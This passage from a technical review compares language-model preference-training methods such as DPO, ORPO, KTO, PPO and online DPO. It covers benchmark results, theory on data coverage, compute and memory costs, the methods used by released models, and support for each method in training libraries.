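ORPO did far worse in a study by Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They used six methods to train three small instruction-tuned models on versions of UltraFeedback, updating only LoRA weights in the attention layers. GPT-5.4-mini then scored 80 turns from each model on MT-Bench.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
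|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from ORPO's results on Llama and Qwen, no score moved by more than 0.3 points, including those for PPO and GRPO. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, an average over 80 turns has a standard error of 0.28, so these smaller changes could be noise. *SimPO* had already found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

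Llama's score fell by 4.2 points with ORPO, which is far too much to be noise. It fell in all eight categories, to 1.3 for the humanities and 1.7 for writing, so the model had evidently lost much of its general ability.

An instruction-tuned starting point may have contributed, because ORPO was designed for pretrained models and its SFT term trains the model to imitate answers written by others. But it can't be the whole explanation. In the SimPO benchmark, where instruction-tuned models trained on their own responses, ORPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3 8B from 26.0% to 28.5% and that of Mistral from 17.1% to 24.5%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the original ORPO loss on UltraFeedback after SFT, it doubled the SFT model's score from 6.7% to 13.4%.

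The learning rate is a more likely cause. In the latter experiments, ORPO worked best at 10⁻⁵ from a pretrained model, but on Llama 8B after SFT on UltraChat, its preference term worked best at 5 × 10⁻⁷. A rate copied from one-stage training could be 20 times too high for a model that already follows instructions. These rates are for full fine-tuning and do not carry over directly to LoRA, but the same mismatch could arise there. SmolLM barely changed under ORPO, which also suggests a setting that harms only some models. Retraining Llama and Qwen at several learning rates and values of λ would show whether the loss itself is the problem.

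The study mainly examined how training changes a model's internal activations. Sinha and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using these activations. The probes did best after KTO, and SimPO left their performance about the same. On Llama and Qwen, they did worse after DPO and ORPO. Yet DPO slightly raised both models' MT-Bench scores and KTO slightly lowered them, so a clearer separation between chosen and rejected responses in the activations did not produce better answers.

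Sinha and colleagues suggest that DPO and ORPO blur the signal because they use differences in log-probability as a standalone classification target, while SimPO uses them to improve the policy iteratively, as PPO does. But SimPO trains on fixed pairs with a logistic loss, just as DPO does, so this cannot explain why the probes did better after SimPO. The paper also traces ORPO's failure to weaker activation of features that were active in the original model. Either the loss or too high a learning rate could have the same effect, so the weaker activation doesn't show which one caused the failure.

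## How do they compare with PPO and other online training?

In most published comparisons, PPO does better than DPO trained on a fixed dataset. Its lead averaged 0.7 points in the best-matched study of 2024 and was 22 points on programming contests in another. Studies that kept the loss the same and changed only the responses still found a gap, so much of PPO's advantage probably comes from training on fresh responses rather than from its update rule. Nearly all of this work tests DPO or IPO. These studies did not test ORPO, KTO or CPL, which probably share DPO's limitation because they are also normally offline.

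### Three differences in one comparison

PPO differs from DPO in that it uses a separate reward model, trains on responses the current policy generates, and uses a different optimiser. Other methods differ from DPO in only one or two of these ways.

| Method | Source of the scores or labels | Source of the responses | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original preference labels | Fixed dataset | DPO loss |
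| RSO | Reward model | SFT model, sampled once | DPO or hinge loss |
| Iterated DPO | Usually a reward model | Latest policy, sampled once per round | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Usually a reward model | Current policy, sampled for every update | DPO loss |
| PPO | Reward model | Current policy, sampled for every batch | Clipped objective with a critic |
| GRPO | Reward model or a program | Current policy, sampled for every batch | Clipped objective without a critic |

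In online DPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is used as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After one DPO update on these pairs, the updated policy generates the next batch of responses. This is a reinforcement learning loop with the DPO loss. Iterated DPO follows the same process in a few large rounds. The preference labels can also come from another language model or from the policy itself. Winata and colleagues class these variants as online DPO too.

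### What a fixed dataset cannot correct

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each, and C, which is nonsense, 0.01. The dataset compares only A with B, and people prefer A 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as probable as B, whatever the probability of C.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
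|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy that leaves C alone | 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.010 | 0.582 | 0.11 |
| Policy that drifts to C | 0.292 | 0.108 | 0.600 | 0.582 | 2.14 |

DPO cannot distinguish between the last two policies. Updates on A and B can raise the probability of C as a side effect, just as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

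Online training would expose the drift, because 60% of the last policy's samples are C. Suppose the reward model has never seen C and wrongly scores it as highly as A, giving rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The KL penalty would still be log(0.6/0.01) = 4.1 for every C. The objective that PPO maximises is then −1.25 for the drifting policy and 0.62 for the other, so PPO would move the policy back. Online DPO would also correct the error, because the drifting policy's implied rewards predict that 99% of people prefer C to A, whereas the reward model predicts an even split.

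However, fresh samples help only if the reward model is roughly right. If it gave C a reward of 5, the best policy under the KL penalty would produce C 45% of the time.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove a general version of this. Any policy that PPO can find from a preference dataset also minimises DPO's loss, but PPO cannot find some of the policies that do. They also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable.

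The technical term for what the dataset lacks is coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider data sampled from the reference model and define global coverage as a limit C on one ratio:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. In the example, a policy that always produces C has a ratio of 100, while no policy within a divergence of 0.5 has a ratio above about 22. For a language model, the global limit is extremely large because the reference model gives almost every possible text a probability close to zero.

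Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the optimal policy, while online RLHF needs only local coverage. Online RLHF needs less because it measures KL divergence on the policy's own samples, which lets it keep the policy in the region where the data are informative. A policy trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. It needs no reward model. In the example, the divergence that HyPO penalises is 2.14 for the drifting policy and 0.11 for the other. On TL;DR, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO with GPT-4 as the judge and stayed closer to the reference model.

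Song and colleagues also point out that it is sometimes desirable for probability to move to responses outside the data. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a network that generalises well should make both the chosen and the rejected ones less likely and a better, unseen response more likely. DPO's loss does not distinguish this shift from an undesirable one.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

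Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. In the table, the APPS score is the percentage of introductory programming problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and ten that passed the public tests were then tested on the hidden ones.

| Task | Model | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
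| HH-RLHF, reward-model score | Llama-2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, % safe | Llama-2 7B | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Llama-2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, % solved | Code Llama 34B | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, % solved | Code Llama 34B | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Iterated DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF and all of it on safety, but none on helpfulness. It did worse than SFT alone on code. When GPT-4 compared answers to HH-RLHF prompts, it rated PPO's answer better than DPO's 42% of the time and worse 30% of the time, with the rest ties. PPO beat iterated DPO 36% of the time and lost 28% of the time.

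DPO's safety score depended heavily on the starting model and the preference pairs. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Further SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. The gain from further SFT fits the coverage argument, since that training brought the reference model closer to the responses in the pairs.

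PPO's results depended just as much on its settings. The first version solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far below SFT and iterated DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. A study that tested only the first version would have reported the opposite ranking. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the tuned PPO was no better than SFT (29.4% against 30.0%). The DPO model that scored zero on CodeContests wrote many meaningless snippets, which looks like a collapse in training. A gentler setting might have avoided it.

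Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) matched the two methods more closely in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was the same size as the policy and learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

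| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, which is narrowly statistically significant. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

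PPO could also use a large reward model and unlabelled questions, which ordinary DPO cannot. With UltraFeedback, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the GSM8K score from 53% to 58%, although the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. When Ivison and colleagues combined a reward model of that size with unlabelled questions from GSM8K's training set, the score reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT.

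Neither study shows which of the three differences was responsible, because PPO differed in all three ways. The comparisons with PPO in the ORPO and CPL papers have the same problem.

### Fresh responses with the same loss

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss for both online and offline training, so that the optimiser was the same in both. They relabelled four datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. For the online runs, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge new pairs of responses from the policy.

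Training eventually made both the online and offline policies worse, so the researchers compared them at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The online policies generally won more often at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers searched over settings only for the offline runs. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

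Fresh samples help PPO more when the reference model rarely writes the kind of response the reward favours. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how many responses PPO sampled before updating on them, so that later updates in a large batch used older responses. Fresher samples led to faster progress when the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, but made almost no difference when it favoured answers of average length. The benefit was largest when the preference data also differed from what the reference model wrote. Reusing the same samples for up to eight updates did not harm PPO, probably because its clipped objective limits the effect of stale samples.

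The clearest measurement of freshness comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the copy that generates responses received the policy's latest weights. For chat prompts, an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The table gives accuracies and win rates in percent. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

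| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
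| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO in this experiment already had a reward model (or the checking program) and trained on the model's own responses, much as RSO does. Online DPO, which refreshes those responses during training, added 23 points on AlpacaEval 2, 12 on Arena-Hard and 5 on Math500. It closed the whole gap to GRPO on three of the four benchmarks and about three-quarters of it on Arena-Hard. Under a second judge, an older GPT-4, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on both chat benchmarks.

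The refreshes did not have to be frequent. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chat, where the researchers used only 1,000 prompts, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, but every five or ten worked well.

Longer answers may inflate the gain on chat, because the reward model favoured them and the online policies' answers grew longer during training. In some runs, the researchers also refreshed the reference model along with the generator, which may inflate the gain by letting the policy move further from where it started. The same change accounted for most of the gain in the Humanline experiments. However, Tang and colleagues found a gap at equal KL divergence, so a looser constraint cannot be the whole explanation.

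Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding an SFT term to online DPO on mathematics. Even without the term, the chosen responses did not lose much probability, so likelihood displacement seems to be less of a problem when the pairs are freshly generated.

### Why should fresh responses help?

The advantage is puzzling because, as with RSO, the reward model's labels add no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO are equivalent at the optimum even with limited data, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the policy can reach the optimum.

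In practice they found a gap of 10 to 12 points on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models, and it stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. Online and offline training both used DPO with identical settings. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. This was a single round of sampling, so it is closer to RSO or iterated DPO than to fully online training.

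The two papers tested several explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Tang and colleagues trained offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | A clear gap remained on three of four datasets |
| Fixed datasets contain poor responses | Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs from a finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
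| Online training takes more steps | Swamy and colleagues gave both sides the same number | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the search easier | Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of online prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models can use more varied data than policies | Swamy and colleagues took all pairs from the SFT model | A round of online DPO still improved the DPO policy |

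The first test rules out variety alone as the explanation, but it does not refute the coverage argument. The shuffled data cover the responses that the online policy produced during training. An offline policy that changes differently as it trains can still drift to responses absent from the data. Light shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the later finding that refreshes need not be frequent.

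Weaker regularisation is also hard to rule out as a cause of the gap between offline and online training. Swamy and colleagues argue against it because both used the same regulariser. But DPO's regulariser acts only on the responses in its training pairs, so it should restrain the policy better when the policy generated those responses itself. Their stronger evidence is that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, did not close the whole gap in earlier experiments.

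The last test in the table also helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of the fresh samples. The researchers trained one policy on pairs from the SFT model labelled by GPT-4o, and another on samples from the same SFT model labelled by a reward model. The two performed about equally well, so the reward model added nothing by itself. The gain came from training on new responses sampled from the DPO policy, though a reward model was still needed to label them.

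Given the same data and starting checkpoint, reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy's log-probabilities did, and adding DPO's reference model made the policy's predictions worse. Tang and colleagues also found their preference model more accurate than policies of the same size. But improving how accurately a policy ranks responses does not improve the responses it generates. Their offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time and their online policies only about half the time, yet the online policies generated better responses.

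Swamy and colleagues explain this with a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that are good under that rule, while DPO has to learn the harder task directly. As evidence that judging summaries is simple, they found that much smaller reward models selected summaries nearly as well as ones the size of the policy. Liu and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping a reward model in RSO.

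Two further experiments were designed to remove online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly harder than judging one. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by this standard requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test.

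Both results fit the hypothesis, but the second has a simpler explanation. A reward model without access to the human summary will predict ROUGE-L poorly, and training on fresh samples with bad labels should not help whether or not the hypothesis is true. The two-word test is more convincing, although such a short task may also leave less room for improvement.

### When the model cannot express the truth

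The equivalence proof fails if one of the models has too limited a class, meaning the set of functions that its network can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method this limitation favours, assuming unlimited preference data.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
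| **Reward class contains the true reward** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| **Reward class does not contain it** | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | Either can win |

Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example belongs to the upper right case. There, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy, whereas DPO fits preferences with a policy that cannot match them. Online DPO does not always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. The lower left case could arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT. Errors in the reward model then carry over to the policy.

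If the reward model and the policy are both too limited to capture people's true preferences but can express the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO give equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both. This analysis assumes that online DPO gets its labels from people's true preferences. Most practical versions get them from a reward model, so they can't fully achieve the advantage the theorem describes.

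With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted to favor solutions that use few features has an error of about k log d/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 10,000 comparisons and 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are 0.007 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. DPO does worse because the policy's parameters do not preserve the reward's simple structure. This is a mathematical example of the generation-verification gap, but it does not show how simple human preferences are.

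### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the reward model by checking a final answer or running tests. GRPO has become a common way to train on such rewards. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and in the version that Lanchantin and colleagues used, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. GRPO needs no critic because the group's average serves as the baseline. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Online DPO has to skip such prompts too, because it needs both a correct and a wrong answer to form a pair.

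When answers can be checked automatically, neither method needs a learned reward model, so the two differ only in the optimiser and in how recently the model generated the responses it trains on. On mathematics, only the recency of the responses mattered much. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one in online DPO made no substantial difference, nor did adding GRPO's loss.

The earlier results on code disagree. Xu and colleagues used tests to label programs almost perfectly, yet iterated DPO did worse than SFT while PPO improved on it. One possible reason is that their model often failed all five attempts at a problem. In those cases they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which made the pair partly off-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped these problems. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether PPO's optimiser has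 an advantage on hard programming problems.

Evidence from checkable tasks does not carry over directly to subjective preferences. A test suite gives new information about every program the policy writes, while a reward model can only extrapolate from old comparisons. A checker also stays about as accurate when the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model's accuracy fell during training as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. People can also disagree about which of two answers is better, so there may be no single correct result as there is for a sum.

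Even within mathematics, researchers choose problems that the checker can grade. Lanchantin and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise uses only computational problems with definite final answers in its GRPO stage, which scores answers as right or wrong.

Skills transferred poorly between mathematics and chat. Online DPO on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Lanchantin and colleagues' model from 32.0% to only 36.2%. Training on chat alone raised it to 62.8% but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on both kinds of prompt at once, each with its own kind of reward, scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

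## What do they cost to run, and which are in use?

A method's cost depends on how many networks process each response, how many new responses it needs, and how many training runs developers need to find good settings.

### Work per preference pair

The table shows the work for one preference pair in one pass through the data. A unit is one forward pass, in which a network computes the log-probability of one response. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about two more units. Generating a response counts as one unit, although it is slower because the model writes one token at a time. The counts are for networks of equal size and responses of equal length, and exclude the work of processing prompts and training the reward model or ranker.

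| Method | Models in memory | Forward passes | Responses generated | Other networks to train | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 1 | 2 | 0 | None | 6 |
| CPL | 1 | 2 | 0 | None | 6 |
| DPO | 2 | 4 | 0 | None | 8 |
| KTO (pair split in two) | 2 | 8 | 0 | None | 12 |
| RSO | 2 | 4, plus about 17 ranker comparisons | 16 | Ranker | About 58 |
| PPO (two responses) | 4 | At least 8 | 2 | Reward model, critic | At least 18 |

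Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs half as many forward passes as DPO. Both need the same number of backward passes, so if a forward pass over one response counts as one unit of compute and a backward pass as two, ORPO takes 6 units per preference pair and DPO takes 8, a saving of 25%. ORPO also skips the separate SFT stage, which takes 3 units for the chosen response. With one epoch per stage, SFT and DPO together take 11 units, compared with 6 for ORPO. But the original experiments trained ORPO for up to 10 epochs, which takes 60 units, while one epoch of SFT and three of DPO take 27.

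DPO can also avoid most of the reference model's work by storing that model's log-probabilities. For the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, these take about half a megabyte. Over three epochs, storing them lowers DPO's work from 24 units to 20, compared with 18 for ORPO. Over a single epoch, storing them saves memory but no work. TRL, a widely used open training library, has this option but leaves it off by default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. Developers cannot combine it with regular updates to the reference model, such as those in the Humanline variants.

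KTO requires more computation than DPO because it estimates its reference point from mismatched prompts and responses, which both the model being trained and the reference model have to process. The estimate also needs several examples in memory at once. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends at least four per step.

Most of RSO's compute goes into preparing the data. For each prompt, the SFT model generates 64 responses, and the ranker makes 63 comparisons to score them and four more to label the four final pairs. Each pair therefore takes about 50 units to prepare and 8 to train on. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time. They presumably mean elapsed time, because this work can run on many machines at once, whereas training has to proceed batch by batch. They also write that RSO needs only the policy in memory during training,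 which is true only if the reference log-probabilities are already stored.

Preparing a fixed dataset can also take a lot of computation. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. For offline DPO, they collected 6.2 million responses from 24 other models and had a judge model rate each one on four criteria. Online DPO for the smaller model used 2.9 million responses, 12 per prompt. Developers can reuse the offline data for later models, but online responses come from one policy and become outdated as it changes.

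Online DPO took less than 12 hours on 24 computing nodes for the smaller model and 144 for the larger one, or less than 288 and 1,728 node-hours respectively. The smaller run used a third of its nodes only to judge responses.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

The estimate below again assumes 18 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one. The 18 bytes can consist of 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. All networks have 7 billion parameters. The LoRA column assumes that each trained network has 40 million added weights and that PPO's critic shares its frozen weights with the reward model.

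| Set-up | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, CPL, or DPO and KTO with stored reference log-probabilities | 126 GB | 15 GB |
| DPO and KTO with the reference model in memory | 140 GB | 15 GB |
| PPO | 280 GB | 29 GB |

With LoRA, ORPO saves no memory compared with DPO, because DPO can recover the reference model by switching off the added weights. Even with full fine-tuning, ORPO saves only 10%.

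RSO's peak memory use is no higher than DPO's if the ranker is no larger than the policy, because the two train at different times. With a ranker of 11 billion parameters, as Liu and colleagues used, training the ranker would need the most memory, at 198 GB.

These figures leave out the intermediate results that a network keeps for the backward pass. With TRL's default batch of eight pairs, a maximum of 1,024 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of 128,000, the next-token scores alone take up 8.4 GB at 4 bytes per score. ORPO and DPO both need this memory for the policy.

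### The cost of tuning

Searching for good settings can take far more compute than the final run. Xu and colleagues trained their earlier 8-billion-parameter model 60 times with standard DPO, varying the learning rate, β and the batch size. The ten best runs scored within half a point of one another. In a search of this size, ORPO's 25% saving per run would allow 20 more runs. ORPO might need them, because its results depended more on the settings in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

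Changing the loss helped more than choosing among the best settings. Length-normalised DPO, which divides each implied reward by the number of tokens, improved the average score by 5.5 points over SFT, compared with 4.1 for standard DPO. The best β for length-normalised DPO was 25, which for a 250-token response is equivalent to 0.1 without length normalisation.

Settings that work for a small model can fail on a large one. When Xu and colleagues applied their best online settings for the 8-billion-parameter model to an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, its average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. They prevented this with a lower learning rate and a larger β, but needed further runs at the larger size to find those values.

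Published advice on KTO's learning rate also conflicts. KTO's inventors recommend a higher rate than DPO's, but Hugging Face advises staying at or below 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1. That limit is TRL's default rate for DPO. If Hugging Face is right, the SimPO benchmark, which stayed within the limit, may have been fairer to KTO than the inventors' recommendation suggests.

### What released models used

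Closed laboratories disclose little about how they train their models, so published cases come mostly from developers who release their training recipes. These cases show what worked for particular models, but not how common each method is.

Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 with several rounds of SFT and DPO, and added an SFT term to the DPO loss. It also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less computation for large models and did better on instruction following. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI used length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3, after SFT and before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In 2025, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with anchored preference optimisation, the family of losses that includes APO-Zero.

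*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using DPO to improve reasoning as well as to match human preferences. Training the model to imitate certain completions no longer helped, but training it to prefer them over much worse ones did, an approach known as delta learning. The preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model contrast chains of thought from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

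Delta learning assumes that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than the quality of either. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most. Both can be right, because the chosen responses in Pan's experiments were good enough for the policy to learn by imitating them, and those in Olmo 3 were not.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same pairs after SFT. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. At first, DPO lowered the model's benchmark accuracy below its SFT level, although the same recipe had not done so in an ordinary model. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, because they had configured these for much higher learning rates. With this change, DPO improved the responses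 and preserved reasoning. TRL's DPO trainer adds a small load-balancing loss by default, so developers training a mixture-of-experts model may want to test with and without it.

*Thomson* (2026) used DPO as a lower-cost way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It skipped the separate SFT stage and added supervised training to DPO where a task needed it. This resembles ORPO's one-stage design but keeps DPO's loss. One round of DPO covered a broad mixture of tasks, and another covered synthetic research tasks with up to 64,000 tokens.

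Of these models, Apertus 1.5 has the most detailed comparison of offline and online DPO. Xu and colleagues tested four variants on an intermediate version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each offline pair consisted of the best and worst responses from the 24 other models. The table shows average benchmark scores in percent.

| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
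| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs mixed | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by only about one point, a much smaller lead than Lanchantin and colleagues found on chat benchmarks. The offline pairs didn't come from the policy itself, but they came from many strong models, which may have made up for that. On the final SFT checkpoints, online DPO did as well as the mixture, so the team used online DPO alone for the 8-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning.

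The 70-billion-parameter model needed both stages. Reinforcement learning had shortened its answers, and online DPO alone left them short and brittle. The team first applied offline DPO, which raised the average answer length from 253 to 501 tokens, and then online DPO. Together, the two stages raised the average benchmark score from 55.3% to 61.2%. The judge used in the offline stage had written 21.6% of the chosen responses itself, so it may have favoured its own style.

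None of these developers report using ORPO, KTO, CPL or RSO's random acceptance step for their final models. Like RSO, though, online DPO trains on generated pairs that another model has scored. KTO's main published use is in OPPO's phone assistant.

### Support in training libraries

Developers are more likely to use a method if a library maintains it. Version 0.24 of Hugging Face's *TRL* library listed DPO, ORPO, KTO and CPO side by side. *TRL v1.0*, released in March 2026, separated stable trainers from experimental ones. Hugging Face may change or remove an experimental trainer in any release and advises against using one in production (Hugging Face, *Experimental*).

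| Trainer | Version 0.24 | Version 1.0, March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Main library | Stable | Stable |
| KTO | Main library | Experimental | Stable |
| ORPO | Main library | Experimental | Experimental |
| CPO | Main library | Experimental | Experimental |

PPO and online DPO are experimental too, while GRPO is stable. TRL has no trainer for CPL. Its DPO trainer includes RSO's hinge loss, but developers have to generate and select the responses themselves. The same trainer also offers IPO, APO-Zero and length-normalised DPO, so developers can try any of these by changing only a setting.

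Hugging Face decides which trainers to promote by weighing how much people use them against how much work they are to maintain, so a demotion does not mean that a method performs badly. KTO returned to the stable group after the developers rewrote its trainer to match the rest of the library.

Other libraries offer less choice. In Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison, OpenRLHF and torchtune supported only DPO for preference training, while LLaMA-Factory offered DPO, KTO and ORPO through TRL. veRL, a library for large-scale reinforcement learning, had no preference training, so the Apertus team ran online DPO with its own modified version.
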